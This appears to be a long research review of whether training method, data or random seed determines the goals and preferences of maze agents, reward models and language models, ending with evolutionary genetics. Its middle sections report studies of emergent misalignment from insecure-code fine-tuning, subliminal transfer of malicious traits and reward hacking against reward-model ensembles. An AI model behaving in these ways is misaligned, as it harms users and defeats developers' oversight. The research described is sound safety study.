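Training did nothing to make an agent's choices between unfamiliar objects consistent, so an agent could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. To test for consistency, Brown and Young scored each object separately for each agent, using the Elo system that rates chess players. The difference between two objects' scores gives the chance that the agent picks one over the other. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's preference in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties.

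So each agent's preferences came close to a ranking. This leaves much less room for arbitrary detail, because 276 unrelated preferences between pairs of objects could take 276 bits to record, while a ranking of 24 objects takes at most log₂(24!), or about 79 bits.

Most of the ranking also follows from the agent's history. In the model that Brown and Young propose, every object x has a value v(x), and reaching neither object has a value of 0. The probability of each outcome is proportional to e^v. Without a distractor, training on a goal g changes the value of every object approximately as follows:

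new v(x) = old v(x) + [s(x, g) / s(g, g)] · (1/τ − old v(g))

Here s(x, g) measures how similarly the network treats x and g, and 1/τ is the value the goal itself reaches by the end of training. Training on a second goal follows the same formula, starting from the values reached after training on the first.

Suppose an agent trains on a red cross and must then choose between a blue cross and a red plus. With the fitted numbers, training raises the value of the red cross by 2.82, from −1.38 to 1.43. The similarity ratio is 0.63 for the blue cross, so its value rises from −1.19 to about 0.57. The ratio is 0.29 for the red plus, so its value rises from −1.84 to −1.02. The model therefore predicts that the agent will reach the blue cross first in about 57% of mazes, the red plus first in 12%, and neither in the rest.

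The model has 57 fitted numbers shared by all 298 agents, while separate scores for every agent and object would require 7,152. On Brown and Young's error measure, uniform guessing scored 0.368 and the best separate scores for each agent reached 0.092. The shared model scored 0.153 on training histories left out of the fitting, about 78% of the way from guessing to the best separate scores. The other 22% may include the effects of chance, but it also includes any faults in the model.

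Earlier goals strongly affected what agents preferred. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. One that trained on a red diamond and then a red cross learned only a weak preference for crosses, probably because its preference for red already led it to the new goal. A version of the model that used only the last goal had an error of 0.207. This is path dependence without randomness, since the order of the goals predicts much of the result.

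### Colour in one study, shape in the other

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace their agents' preferences mainly to colour, while Brown and Young find that shape usually matters more. The studies differ in several ways.

| | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5 × 5 squares | 8 × 8 squares |
| Width of a square in the agent's image | About 13 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Training goals | Mostly a yellow or white line | 12 combinations of colour and shape |
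| Runs per training condition | 100 or 512 | 1 |

Brown and Young's agents didn't always prefer shape to colour. Their model gives each feature a strength. The cross had 8.9, the plus and the ring 6.1, and the diamond 3.5, while blue had 4.8, red 4.5 and black 1.6. An agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. If the diamond had been the only shape in the study, colour would probably have seemed dominant. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained their agents only on lines, which may also be a weak shape for their network.

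The colours also differed. A yellow gem is bright in both of the channels that an agent could have used to find a yellow line. A red line is bright in only one of them, a disadvantage unrelated to its shape. Brown and Young used red and blue, which take one channel each and don't overlap. This may have removed the kind of near tie that made the yellow-line agents so sensitive to their seeds.

The two studies also used different network designs. Poor visibility helps explain the 89% that Langosco and colleagues found, but it matters less for the rebuilt maze, where the squares were almost as large in the agent's image as in Brown and Young's. Because the studies differed in so many ways, comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

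### One run per history

Brown and Young trained only one agent for each history, so they couldn't measure how much difference a new seed would make. Ninety-six of their agents began as copies of 12 agents that had already learned a first goal without a distractor. If one of those 12 picked up an accidental preference, up to eight later agents could inherit it, and the preference would look like an effect of the first goal.

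They argue that symmetries among the many histories partly make up for the missing seeds. For example, red and blue each use one channel, so they should be about equally easy to learn, and their fitted strengths are close. But these strengths are averages over many agents, so accidents that push different agents in opposite directions can cancel out.

*Why2Speak* (2026) trained policies three times with each of two reward objectives. One behavioural measure was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for the first objective, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 for the second. The two averages differ by about 0.06, but runs with the first objective differ from one another by up to 0.18. Someone who trained only one policy with each objective could have wrongly concluded that the first scored higher.

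A better design varies both the seed and the influence under study. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) did this with small language models rather than game players. Each model wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge model with a built-in preference for one animal scored them. For each seed, the researchers ran the training twice from the same initial weights, with judges that preferred different animals. They measured whether the two models' own preferences had diverged toward those of their respective judges. The effects were small, and only 17 of the 46 usable conditions showed a clear one.

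In one condition with otters and beavers, 15 of 16 pairs of runs moved in the judges' direction, and the relative likelihood of the two names shifted by about 5% on average. In a similar condition with elephants and tigers, only 10 of 20 did. The judges largely determined the direction for otters and beavers, where its entropy is about 0.34 bits, but for elephants and tigers the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a coin flip.

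## Language models and reward models retrained with a new random seed

Language models cost far more to retrain than maze agents, so researchers have retrained them less often and mostly at small sizes. In early work, they asked whether developers can treat two training runs with equal test scores as the same model.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) argues that training methods are often underspecified, meaning that they can return many models that do equally well on new data similar to the training data but behave differently elsewhere. The paper contrasts this with structural faults in the data, such as photographs of skin lesions in which doctors had already drawn ink around the ones they judged cancerous. Such faults should mislead every retrained model in the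 same way.

When ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, was trained 50 times with different seeds, its accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs, its accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

For language, D'Amour and colleagues used BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in missing words. They pre-trained it five times on general text, then fine-tuned each copy (trained it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task) 20 separate times. On one task, deciding which noun a pronoun refers to, the 100 resulting models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. They then measured how closely each model's associations between gender and profession followed American employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 on the pronoun task, and from 0.3 to 0.7 on a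 second task, rating how similar two sentences are. Accuracy poorly predicted the correlation on both tasks.

The paper's F statistics compare variation between pre-training runs with variation within them, so they give a rough estimate of how much of the variance comes from the pre-training seed. With 20 fine-tunings per pre-training run, that share is about (F − 1)/(F + 19). For the gender correlation, the formula gives 26% on the pronoun task and 30% on the similarity task, which suggests that most of the variation comes from the fine-tuning seed. For accuracy on the pronoun task, the pre-training seed's share is about 71%. These estimates are imprecise because there were only five pre-training runs.

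The result resembles the split between red and green in the maze, although an association between words isn't a goal. The task didn't require any particular association, and the seed helped determine which one the model learned.

### Repeated pre-training

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 versions of a smaller BERT, trained with different initial weights and data orders. They wanted researchers to separate claims about one trained model, which may have content that came from this randomness, from claims about the training procedure.

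Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did the same for models that write text by predicting the next token. They compared ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally stable across seeds, except in two of the ten largest models, whose loss had jumped during training.

The individual answers varied more than the averages. To measure agreement between two models, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa:

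κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 updates, fell to about 0.5 by 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at 143,000. If two models each use four answer options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5% of questions.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked at the full set of probabilities that models from the same family give to the next token. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed to encode one model's tokens with a code designed for another model. They found four phases:

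- For about 16 updates, every model gives nearly equal probability to every token, so the models barely differ.
- Up to about update 256, they all learn how common each token is, and they become more alike.
- Up to about update 2,000, they start to use context, each in its own way, and diverge sharply.
- After that, the larger models slowly become more alike again, while the smallest hardly do.

Loss kept falling throughout, so all the models were getting better at predicting text while they became less alike. At the end of training, they agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less well on content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives). On rare tokens they differed more at the end of training than at the start. The weaker agreement on content words matters for goals because what a model favours shows mainly in those words.

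Whether the variation shrinks with scale depends on the measure. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), models with 1.3 billion weights still varied greatly between seeds on many benchmarks, even when only the initial weights changed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) retrained models with three billion weights using three seeds, and their average benchmark scores were 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5. The study tested a preliminary stage of training on artificial data, which raised the average by 1.7 to 1.9 points for every seed. But its measured effect on grammar ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a researcher who used only one seed could have concluded either that it harmed grammar or that it helped.

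Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten models with seven billion weights each, but their saved versions are not public. The strongest current models are much larger, and these experiments don't show how much a new seed would change them.

### Twenty-five reward models

A reward model is the clearest case of a learned goal that researchers can retrain with little compute. It learns from human judgements to score a language model's outputs. Suppose a system writes 16 answers to each question and returns the one with the highest score. Its choices then consistently favour whatever the reward model scores highly, so the reward model supplies the system's goal.

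In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pre-trained T5, another Google language model, from five seeds at each of three sizes. They fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task at each size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helping a user in conversation, and checking whether a summary is consistent with its source. No pre-training run covered all of the text, so the seed also determined which part of it each model was trained on.

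For the first two tasks, the models learned from pairs of responses in which people had preferred one to the other. If the responses score r₁ and r₂, the assumed probability that people prefer the second is

1 / (1 + e^(r₁ − r₂))

A reward model's fit to the data depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so a model could add 100 to every score for a given question and fit equally well. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls the two scores towards a sum of zero. Without it, some of the disagreement between models would have come from arbitrary offsets of this kind.

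Accuracy on familiar data hardly depended on the seed. The last two columns of the table show how often two reward models picked the same one of 16 responses.

| Task | Weights | Accuracy (standard deviation) | Same pick, shared pre-training | Same pick, different pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 65.8% (0.3) | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 69.3% (0.7) | 65.1% | 39.4% |
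| Summaries | 3 billion | 71.4% (0.8) | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Conversation | 220 million | 66.7% (0.7) | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| Conversation | 770 million | 68.5% (0.4) | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Conversation | 3 billion | 69.2% (0.6) | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Models with different pre-training seeds chose different responses more than half the time at every size. Random picks would agree only 6% of the time, so the models still agreed much more often than chance. Agreement did not clearly increase with model size, and among models that shared their pre-training, it decreased.

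If two independent draws match with probability 0.4, each draw has an entropy of at least log₂(1/0.4), or about 1.3 bits. Someone who knew the method and the data would therefore need at least 1.3 more bits on average to specify which of the 16 summaries a reward model picks. We can't add these bits up over thousands of questions, because one quirk in a reward model may affect many of its picks. Some of the 16 summaries may also be almost equally good, in which case a different pick needn't mean a very different goal.

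When the largest models chose the best of 64 summaries, the average score they gave rose from 0.67 for a random summary to 2.88 for the chosen one. Models from other pre-training seeds gave the same chosen summaries an average of 2.35, which is about a quarter less improvement.

Training a language model against a reward model increases the disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original language model:

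average reward − λ × (KL divergence from the original model)

As training went on, the reward models' rankings of the language model's outputs agreed less. Agreement fell most when λ was small, and it was lower between reward models with different pre-training seeds. The language model's outputs were becoming less like those the reward models had been trained on, and the human judgements constrained the reward models less on these unfamiliar outputs.

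### What averaging the reward models fixed

One remedy is to combine several reward models, since averaging should cancel errors that differ between seeds, as Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld had argued for classifiers. Eisenstein and colleagues tried groups of five. They judged the results with a larger reward model and, as a check, a separate language model that had not been trained on the same preference data.

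When a single reward model of the largest size chose among 64 summaries, an even larger reward model preferred its choice to the original language model's output 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% when the choice was made by five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, and to 90.0% when the five had different pre-training seeds.

Averaging reward models helped more under strong optimisation. In the conversation task with the smallest reward models and λ at 0.025, the final average score was −0.35 with a single reward model, 0.04 with the average of five that shared pre-training, and 1.22 with the average of five that had different pre-training. Under weaker optimisation, with λ at 0.3, the scores were 0.64, 0.67 and 0.68 respectively. Seed-specific errors in a reward model did little harm unless another model was strongly optimised against it.

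Combining reward models didn't help with errors that all of them shared. The individual models mostly rewarded the same habits, so their average did too. In the conversation task, about half of the final answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the human data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the goal was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because making fewer claims leaves less room for error.

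Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement between reward models trained with different seeds is a good measure of uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimates it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Agreement between the models is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

Later work also found that reward models disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models identically from one model with two billion weights. They disagreed about the difference in score between a good response and a bad one, which a constant offset between their scores can't explain. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), training a pair of language models raised the average variance in a group of preference models' judgements of their outputs from 0.0051 to 0.0139.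 After training, 33.7% of comparisons were contentious enough to have ranked in the top 10% before it.

It is less clear how developers should use the disagreement. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) tested whether a model learns more from prompts on which judges disagree than from random ones. The advantage was 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 in three runs, which is too little evidence to establish an effect. A method that relies on disagreement also can't detect errors that all the reward models share.

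### Fine-tuning that changes a model's character

A small amount of fine-tuning can change how a language model behaves on unrelated subjects. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the best-known example, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on computer code with security flaws. The models then behaved in toxic and harmful ways on general prompts, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational caused the effect. In related work, models trained on outdated names for birds sometimes took on the persona of someone from a past century.

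The direction of the change seems systematic. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned two OpenAI models and two from Alibaba's Qwen family on insecure code, and alignment scores fell in all four. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tested whether different learning schedules could lead training to a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well without the broad misalignment, and found no strong example. The model's internal activity before fine-tuning also helped predict which questions would later draw misaligned answers, so part of the pattern was already present.

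The size of the seed's effect is harder to establish. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight models and thirteen datasets but uses only one fine-tuning seed for each of the 104 combinations. The models differed widely in how susceptible they were to misalignment, with no clear relationship to size, and some of those differences could be due to the seed. Small features of the data can also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once. When the researchers evened out a minor property of the data without changing its meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Two datasets that look equivalent to a developer may therefore produce different characters for reasons unrelated to the seed.

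### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, which contained no reference to owls, and the student began to name owls as its favourite animal more often. This effect, called subliminal learning, occurs mainly when the teacher and student start from the same weights, so it depends partly on random details of those weights.

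Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, explain how the trait gets across. With a single neutral prompt for comparison, the argument runs as follows:

1. Let P_owl(r) be the probability that the teacher writes the numbers r when told to love owls, and P_0(r) the probability under the neutral prompt. The preference gap is G(r) = log P_owl(r) − log P_0(r).
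2. The teacher writes under the owl prompt, so the average gap in its data is the KL divergence of P_owl from P_0. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the owl prompt changes the numbers at all.
3. A student with the same weights assigns the same probabilities, so the data look to it slightly more like the work of an owl-lover.
4. Training makes the data more probable, which moves the student a little in the direction the owl prompt would have moved it. If these small steps add up to more than the other influences on the student along that direction, it acquires the preference.

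Suppose the owl prompt raises the chance that a list ends in an even digit from 50% to 52%. Each list carries about 0.0012 bits of evidence for that prompt, but 10,000 independent lists carry about 11.5 bits, or odds of nearly 3,000 to 1.

The measurements are consistent with slow accumulation. The correlation between an example's gap and its immediate effect on the student was only 0.05 to 0.27. When Liu and colleagues sorted the examples into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation rose to 0.77 to 0.85. Penalising movement along the trait direction reduced the share of a Qwen model's responses that showed the transferred malicious behaviour from 29.5% to 6.4%.

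They also tested transfer between Qwen, Llama (from Meta) and Gemma (from Google). Students named owls in 6.8% to 29.3% of answers when their teacher was the same model, compared with 0.8% to 2.1% when it was a different model, even though each student trained on the examples with the largest gaps as calculated with that student. The three models differ in design, training data and seed, so this comparison can't show that different initial weights alone block the transfer.

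The results also varied widely between training seeds. Three Qwen students meant to acquire a love of tigers named tigers at an average rate of 16.1%, with a standard deviation of 25.9 points. For three students, that average and spread imply that one had a rate of about 46% and the other two had rates adding up to about 2%. The untrained model's rate was 7.9%, so one student acquired the preference strongly and the other two became less likely to name tigers. Transfer of malicious behaviour varied much less, averaging 29.5% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

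In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) doubt that the effect is robust. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments, the transfer was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The transferred preference also depended so heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, that it barely counts as a goal. One group of students named wolves in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without it.

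Cloud and colleagues found stronger and more consistent transfer through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Nief and colleagues say OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service works, while *Persona-Model Collapse* describes it as training all the weights. If that description is right, the effect can't be purely a product of LoRA.

Nief and colleagues also found that the seed used to generate the teacher's numbers mattered much more than the student's training seed. Whether the teacher's random draws add to K(goal | method, data) depends on what counts as data. If the data include the numbers themselves, the draws are already part of the data and add nothing. If we know only that the teacher loved wolves and wrote 10,000 lists, the draws are noise that helps determine whether the student will love wolves too.

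### Agreement between separately trained models

Separately trained models also have a lot in common. Reward models from five pre-training seeds all gave higher scores to lists, and models from two companies became misaligned after training on the same insecure code. Fehlauer and colleagues mention a stronger hypothesis, that many kinds of models, including those trained on images, are converging on the same representation of the world.

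Unlike retraining with a new seed, comparing different companies' models also varies the design and some of the data, so agreement is more informative than disagreement. If several companies' models share a preference, the seed probably didn't determine it, because each model had its own. But agreement doesn't show where the preference came from. Laboratories train on much of the same public text, so their models may be repeating a common source rather than independently developing a preference that any capable system would develop.

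Comparing different companies' models can't isolate the effect of the random seed. Before any training on numbers, Liu and colleagues asked a Qwen model and a Llama model of similar size about their favourite animals. The Qwen model named dogs in 10.3% of its answers and the Llama model in 0.11%. The seed could be responsible, but so could the training text, the later fine-tuning or the default system prompt. Finding out how much of the difference is due to chance would require training one of the models again from the beginning with a new seed.

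## Mutation, drift and selection in evolved preferences

Nobody can rerun human evolution with new mutations, but geneticists can count the random changes that enter a genome at each birth. Theorists have also tried to work out how quickly selection can add information to the genome.

### The random bits in one birth

Porubsky, Dashnow and colleagues (2025), in *Human de novo mutation rates from a four-generation pedigree reference*, sequenced 28 members of one family with five technologies. They found an average of 74.5 new point mutations (changes to a single letter of DNA) per child. Geneticists often quote a figure of about 70. The true number is probably a little higher than either, since *Human acrocentric chromosome short arm de novo mutation and recombination* found one to ten point mutations per child in highly repetitive regions that most earlier studies excluded.

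We can convert the 74.5 mutations into bits as follows:

1. A child has two copies of the genome, or about 6 billion bases. Specifying one position takes log₂(6 billion) ≈ 32.5 bits.
2. A base can change into any of three others, which takes another 1.6 bits to specify. Each mutation therefore takes about 34 bits.
3. A list of 74.5 mutations takes about 2,540 bits.
4. The order of the list doesn't matter, which saves log₂(74.5!) ≈ 360 bits and leaves about 2,180.

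With 70 mutations, the total is about 2,050 bits. The actual entropy is somewhat lower because mutations don't fall evenly. In centromeres, the repetitive regions where paired chromosome strands join, the rate is up to 2.8 times the average. But point mutations are only some of the new mutations in each child. Porubsky and colleagues estimate 98 to 206 of all kinds, many of which lengthen or shorten a repeated sequence. Each additional year of the father's age adds about 1.55 small mutations, or roughly 43 random bits.

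Recombination also adds random bits. The family's chromosomes had crossed over at about 68 places per child. Specifying all 68 to within 2,500 bases, roughly the study's precision, takes about 1,100 bits. Recombination determines which existing variants a child inherits together, whereas mutation creates new ones.

### Why most mutations leave no trace

Less than 15% of the human genome is under detectable selection, according to *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022). If mutations fell evenly across the genome, at most about 11 of a child's 74.5 point mutations would be in those regions. Some of those 11 would also have no effect, because different DNA sequences can specify the same protein.

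Drift then removes most of the new variants. A population of N people has 2N copies of each stretch of DNA, and a new mutation starts in one of them. In the Wright–Fisher model, a new neutral mutation has about a 37% chance of disappearing in the next generation. Eventually, all copies of that stretch will descend from one of today's 2N copies, and without selection each is equally likely to be the ancestor. The mutation therefore has a 1 in 2N chance of spreading to everyone, or 1 in 20,000 for N = 10,000.

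Nearly every mutation disappears, but random content still builds up in the species. Each of the 2N genome copies in a new generation carries about 37 new point mutations. If all were neutral, each would have a 1 in 2N chance of becoming universal, so about 37 mutations from every generation would eventually spread to the whole species, regardless of its size. Listing those 37 would take about 1,100 bits. Most of them would not affect what the animals do or prefer.

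### How fast can selection add information?

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Kimura (1961) measured genetic information by how unlikely a result would be by chance. Suppose a variant makes up a fraction p of the population, and selection makes it universal. Without selection, the variant would have become universal with probability p, so selection has added log₂(1/p) bits. Kimura showed that the rate at which selection adds information is proportional to the "substitutional load", the reduction in fitness that comes with replacing a variant by a better one. With a load of 0.199 per generation, the rate is 0.199 / ln 2, or about 0.29 bits per generation. Kimura estimated that evolution had added around 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began.

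Robert Worden derived a similar limit in 1995 and defended it in a postscript, *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022). Worden's measure concerns observable traits. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection makes all of them blue, the species gains one bit. For n offspring per pair, the long-term limit is about

log₂(n / 2) bits per generation

With four offspring, of which two survive on average, the limit is one bit. With sixteen, it is three bits. This is the total for the whole species across all its traits.

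In 1999 the physicist David MacKay reached a very different result for sexual populations. In his model, a genome has L bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and then the less fit half dies. In a random starting population, the number of good bits has a standard deviation of √L / 2. The top half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so one round of selection adds about 0.4√L good bits per genome. Recombination then reshuffles the survivors' genes and restores the variation, so the next round can add about as many. If L is 100 million, the gain is about 4,000 good bits per generation. Without recombination, the gain is roughly one bit, because new variation comes only from mutation.

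Part of the disagreement is about what counts as information. Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, defines information differently from MacKay. On Watkins's definition, if each bit is good with probability 1/2 + ε, the information that selection has put into the genome is about

2Lε² / ln 2

In the example, the first generation gives ε = 0.00004, so the 4,000 extra good bits contain less than half a bit of information. But the information grows with the square of ε, so after a thousand generations at the same pace, when ε is 0.04, the total is about 460,000 bits, an average of 460 per generation. Even on the stricter measure, MacKay's model far exceeds Worden's limit.

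Worden's main reply is that fitness doesn't add up in this way. A protein's folding is not a sum of separate contributions from its bases. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if any one enzyme fails, so its effectiveness is closer to a product than a sum. Worden also considers a new organ that needs 40 bits and evolves in ten stages of four bits each. At the start of each stage, one animal in 16 has the right traits by chance, and those traits give a 2% advantage. They take about 130 generations to spread to half the population, so the ten stages take about 1,300 generations and add only 0.03 bits per generation.

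This example assumes that each stage starts only after the last one has spread. If the ten improvements were useful independently, recombination could combine them in the same animals, and all ten could spread during the same 130 generations. Replacing a sum with a product doesn't remove MacKay's effect either, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. In simulations by Hledík and colleagues where the effects of genes multiply, recombination still let selection maintain more information. Worden's objection is much stronger for improvements that are useless or harmful without one another, since recombination also breaks up good combinations.

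The 1995 argument also contains a mistake. Hledík (2024), in *Genetic information and biological optimization*, points out that Worden's genetic measure can rise without any selection. Drift makes a varied population more uniform, and this uniformity counts as information under the measure even when the surviving variant spread by chance. Hledík finds that the limit holds if genotype frequencies change without randomness and there is no recombination, but human populations meet neither condition.

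### The 25-megabyte estimate

*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses the one-bit limit to estimate how much meaningful information a human genome can hold. It relies on a principle from population genetics, "one mutation, one death", which holds that each harmful mutation causes one death on average, however mild it is. A mutation that kills its carrier at once causes one death, while a mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 people before it causes a death. Every meaningful base therefore needs the same amount of selection to preserve it.

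Yudkowsky assumed that mammals have about one bit of selection per generation and one copying error per 100 million bases. Selection could then preserve about 100 million meaningful bases. At two bits per base, this is 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes.

Yudkowsky wrote a program to check the result, but its output didn't match. In the simulation, each pair had four children and the fitter half of the population survived. Wei Dai, a commenter, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information grew as the inverse square of the mutation rate. Making mutations ten times rarer allowed a hundred times as much information, rather than the predicted ten times.

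A summary on the discussion site LessWrong identifies the error. A single death can remove many mutations, even if one mutation causes one death. If animals carry M harmful mutations on average and mate at random, the number per animal varies by about √M. Removing the half of the population with more mutations therefore lowers the average by roughly √M. For M = 10,000, one generation of selection removes around 100 mutations per genome.

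Yudkowsky added a warning to the essay advising readers not to cite the calculation. The genome may still contain less than 25 megabytes of meaningful information, but this argument doesn't show it. At a mutation rate of one in 100 million, the inverse square is 10¹⁶, millions of times the number of bases in the genome, so the length of the genome would be the tighter limit.

### Separating selection from drift

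Watkins defines the information in a genome in a way that distinguishes selection from drift. In Watkins's thought experiment, Alice, a geneticist in prison, can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. She chooses which flies reproduce for many generations and then releases them. Her colleague Bob catches one, reads its genome and tries to work out which breeding rule she used. The information in the genome is the most that Alice could reliably send this way, which information theorists call the channel capacity. Drift also affects which flies leave descendants, but it carries no message from Alice.

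For asexual flies, the capacity is at most roughly (log N) / u, where N is the population size and u is the mutation rate per position. With sexual reproduction and a long genome, it is about 0.11 / u². At a mutation rate of one in a thousand, Alice could send about 115,000 bits by breeding the flies sexually. If she used a short genome and kept every fly identical, she could send only about 690 bits.

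The larger message is spread so thinly that, with 100 million positions, each one would match Alice's target only about 52% of the time. Chance would almost entirely determine any single position, but the genome as a whole would still carry her message. Watkins's calculation assumes that every child mixes genes from the entire population, and that the population is larger than about 1/(4u), which at the human mutation rate means more than 20 million. For humans, Hledík and colleagues use an effective population size (the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift) of about 10,000.

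### Population size

Hledík and colleagues measure the information that selection adds to a genome as the KL divergence between the distribution of outcomes evolution would produce with selection and the distribution it would produce without it. If selection fixes n bases exactly and doesn't affect the others, it adds 2n bits. In a second population evolving under identical conditions, those n bases would be the same, but the others, which are the genome's noise-derived content, would probably differ.

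The balance depends on Ns, the population size multiplied by the reproductive advantage s. Take a position with two possible variants, one of which has an advantage of 0.1%. If each individual carries one copy and mutation is rare, the population will have the better variant with a long-run probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−2Ns))

| Population size | Ns | Chance of having the better variant | Bits from selection | Bits from chance |
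|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 55% | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 88% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 10 | almost 100% | almost 1 | almost 0 |

The advantage is the same in every row, but drift almost completely hides its effect in a population of 100, while in a population of 10,000 the advantage almost always determines the outcome.

Population size also limits how fast information can accumulate. Hledík and colleagues prove that the gain per generation is at most

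k · N · C

Here k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection acts on both parents. C measures variation in fitness as the KL divergence between parents chosen by selection and parents drawn at random. With an effective population of 10,000 and C = 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, this would allow 600 million bits, a tenth of what the human genome can store. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that humans accumulated that much information, since some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

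The bound also explains why Kimura and Worden found much lower limits, which describe the extreme case of strong, deterministic selection. If a variant begins in one individual and only its carriers can reproduce, it takes over in a single generation and selection gains one bit per unit of C. Weak selection only slightly raises the variant's chance of spreading, but it can gain up to N bits per unit of C. Strong selection is less efficient because much of its effect is to make the variant spread faster, which doesn't change the final genome.

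In one simulation, a population of 40 had 1,000 positions affecting a single trait, with Ns = 0.4 at each position. Selection maintained 88 bits of information about the trait, which moved it far outside the range that chance alone would produce. Each position supplied only 0.088 of a possible 1 bit, and chance accounted for the rest. Selection could similarly determine a preference quite precisely while chance decided most of the many genes behind it.

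### Preferences with nothing to hold them in place

For chance to decide the preference itself, selection on the preference has to be weak compared with drift. Mate choice is the best-studied candidate. In the early 1980s, Russell Lande and Mark Kirkpatrick separately modelled how a preference and an ornament could evolve together. Kirkpatrick's version is the simpler one:

1. Some males have long tails, which make them more likely to die before breeding. Some females prefer long-tailed males, and the rest mate at random. The preference doesn't affect how many offspring a female has.
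2. Females with the preference mate with long-tailed males more often, so their offspring tend to inherit genes for both. *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* explains that the correlation usually comes from this pattern of mating, since the genes that affect a female's senses are seldom the ones that build a male's ornament.
3. If long tails become more common, the preference therefore becomes more common too.
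4. For a given number of choosy females, there is a frequency of long tails at which the mating advantage exactly cancels the extra deaths. Long-tailed and short-tailed males then have equal numbers of offspring, and selection no longer changes either the tails or the preference.
5. A different number of choosy females gives a different balance point. Together, these points form a line of equilibria.

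Let s be the share of long-tailed males that die because of their tails. Let a be how many times as likely a choosy female is to pick a long-tailed male when both kinds are equally common. If a fraction p of females have the preference, the balancing fraction of males born with genes for long tails is

t = [p(a − 1)(1 − s) − s] / [s(a(1 − s) − 1)]

With s = 0.2 and a = 3, long tails disappear if fewer than 12.5% of females prefer them, and become universal if more than 30% do. Between those thresholds, 43% of males have long tails if 20% of females prefer them, and 71% do if 25% of females prefer them.

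Drift can move a population along this line. In a population with 1,000 copies of the preference gene, drift typically changes a frequency of 20% by about 1.3 percentage points in one generation. A change of five points takes about 16 generations, or about 1,600 in a population a hundred times as large. The tails would change more slowly in response, over about a hundred generations. If drift moves the population off the line, selection on tails brings it back, but usually to a different point. Two isolated populations with the same starting genes and environment could therefore end up with different preferences.

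The line isn't always stable. In Lande's version, which treats tail length and preference as continuous quantities, both move away from the line at increasing speed if the genetic correlation between them is strong enough. Biologists call this Fisherian runaway, and a chance event early on can determine its direction. *Effects of female preference intensity on the permissiveness of sexual trait polymorphisms* uses Kirkpatrick's model to study how large a random disturbance a population can undergo and still return to the line.

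### Widowbirds and peacocks

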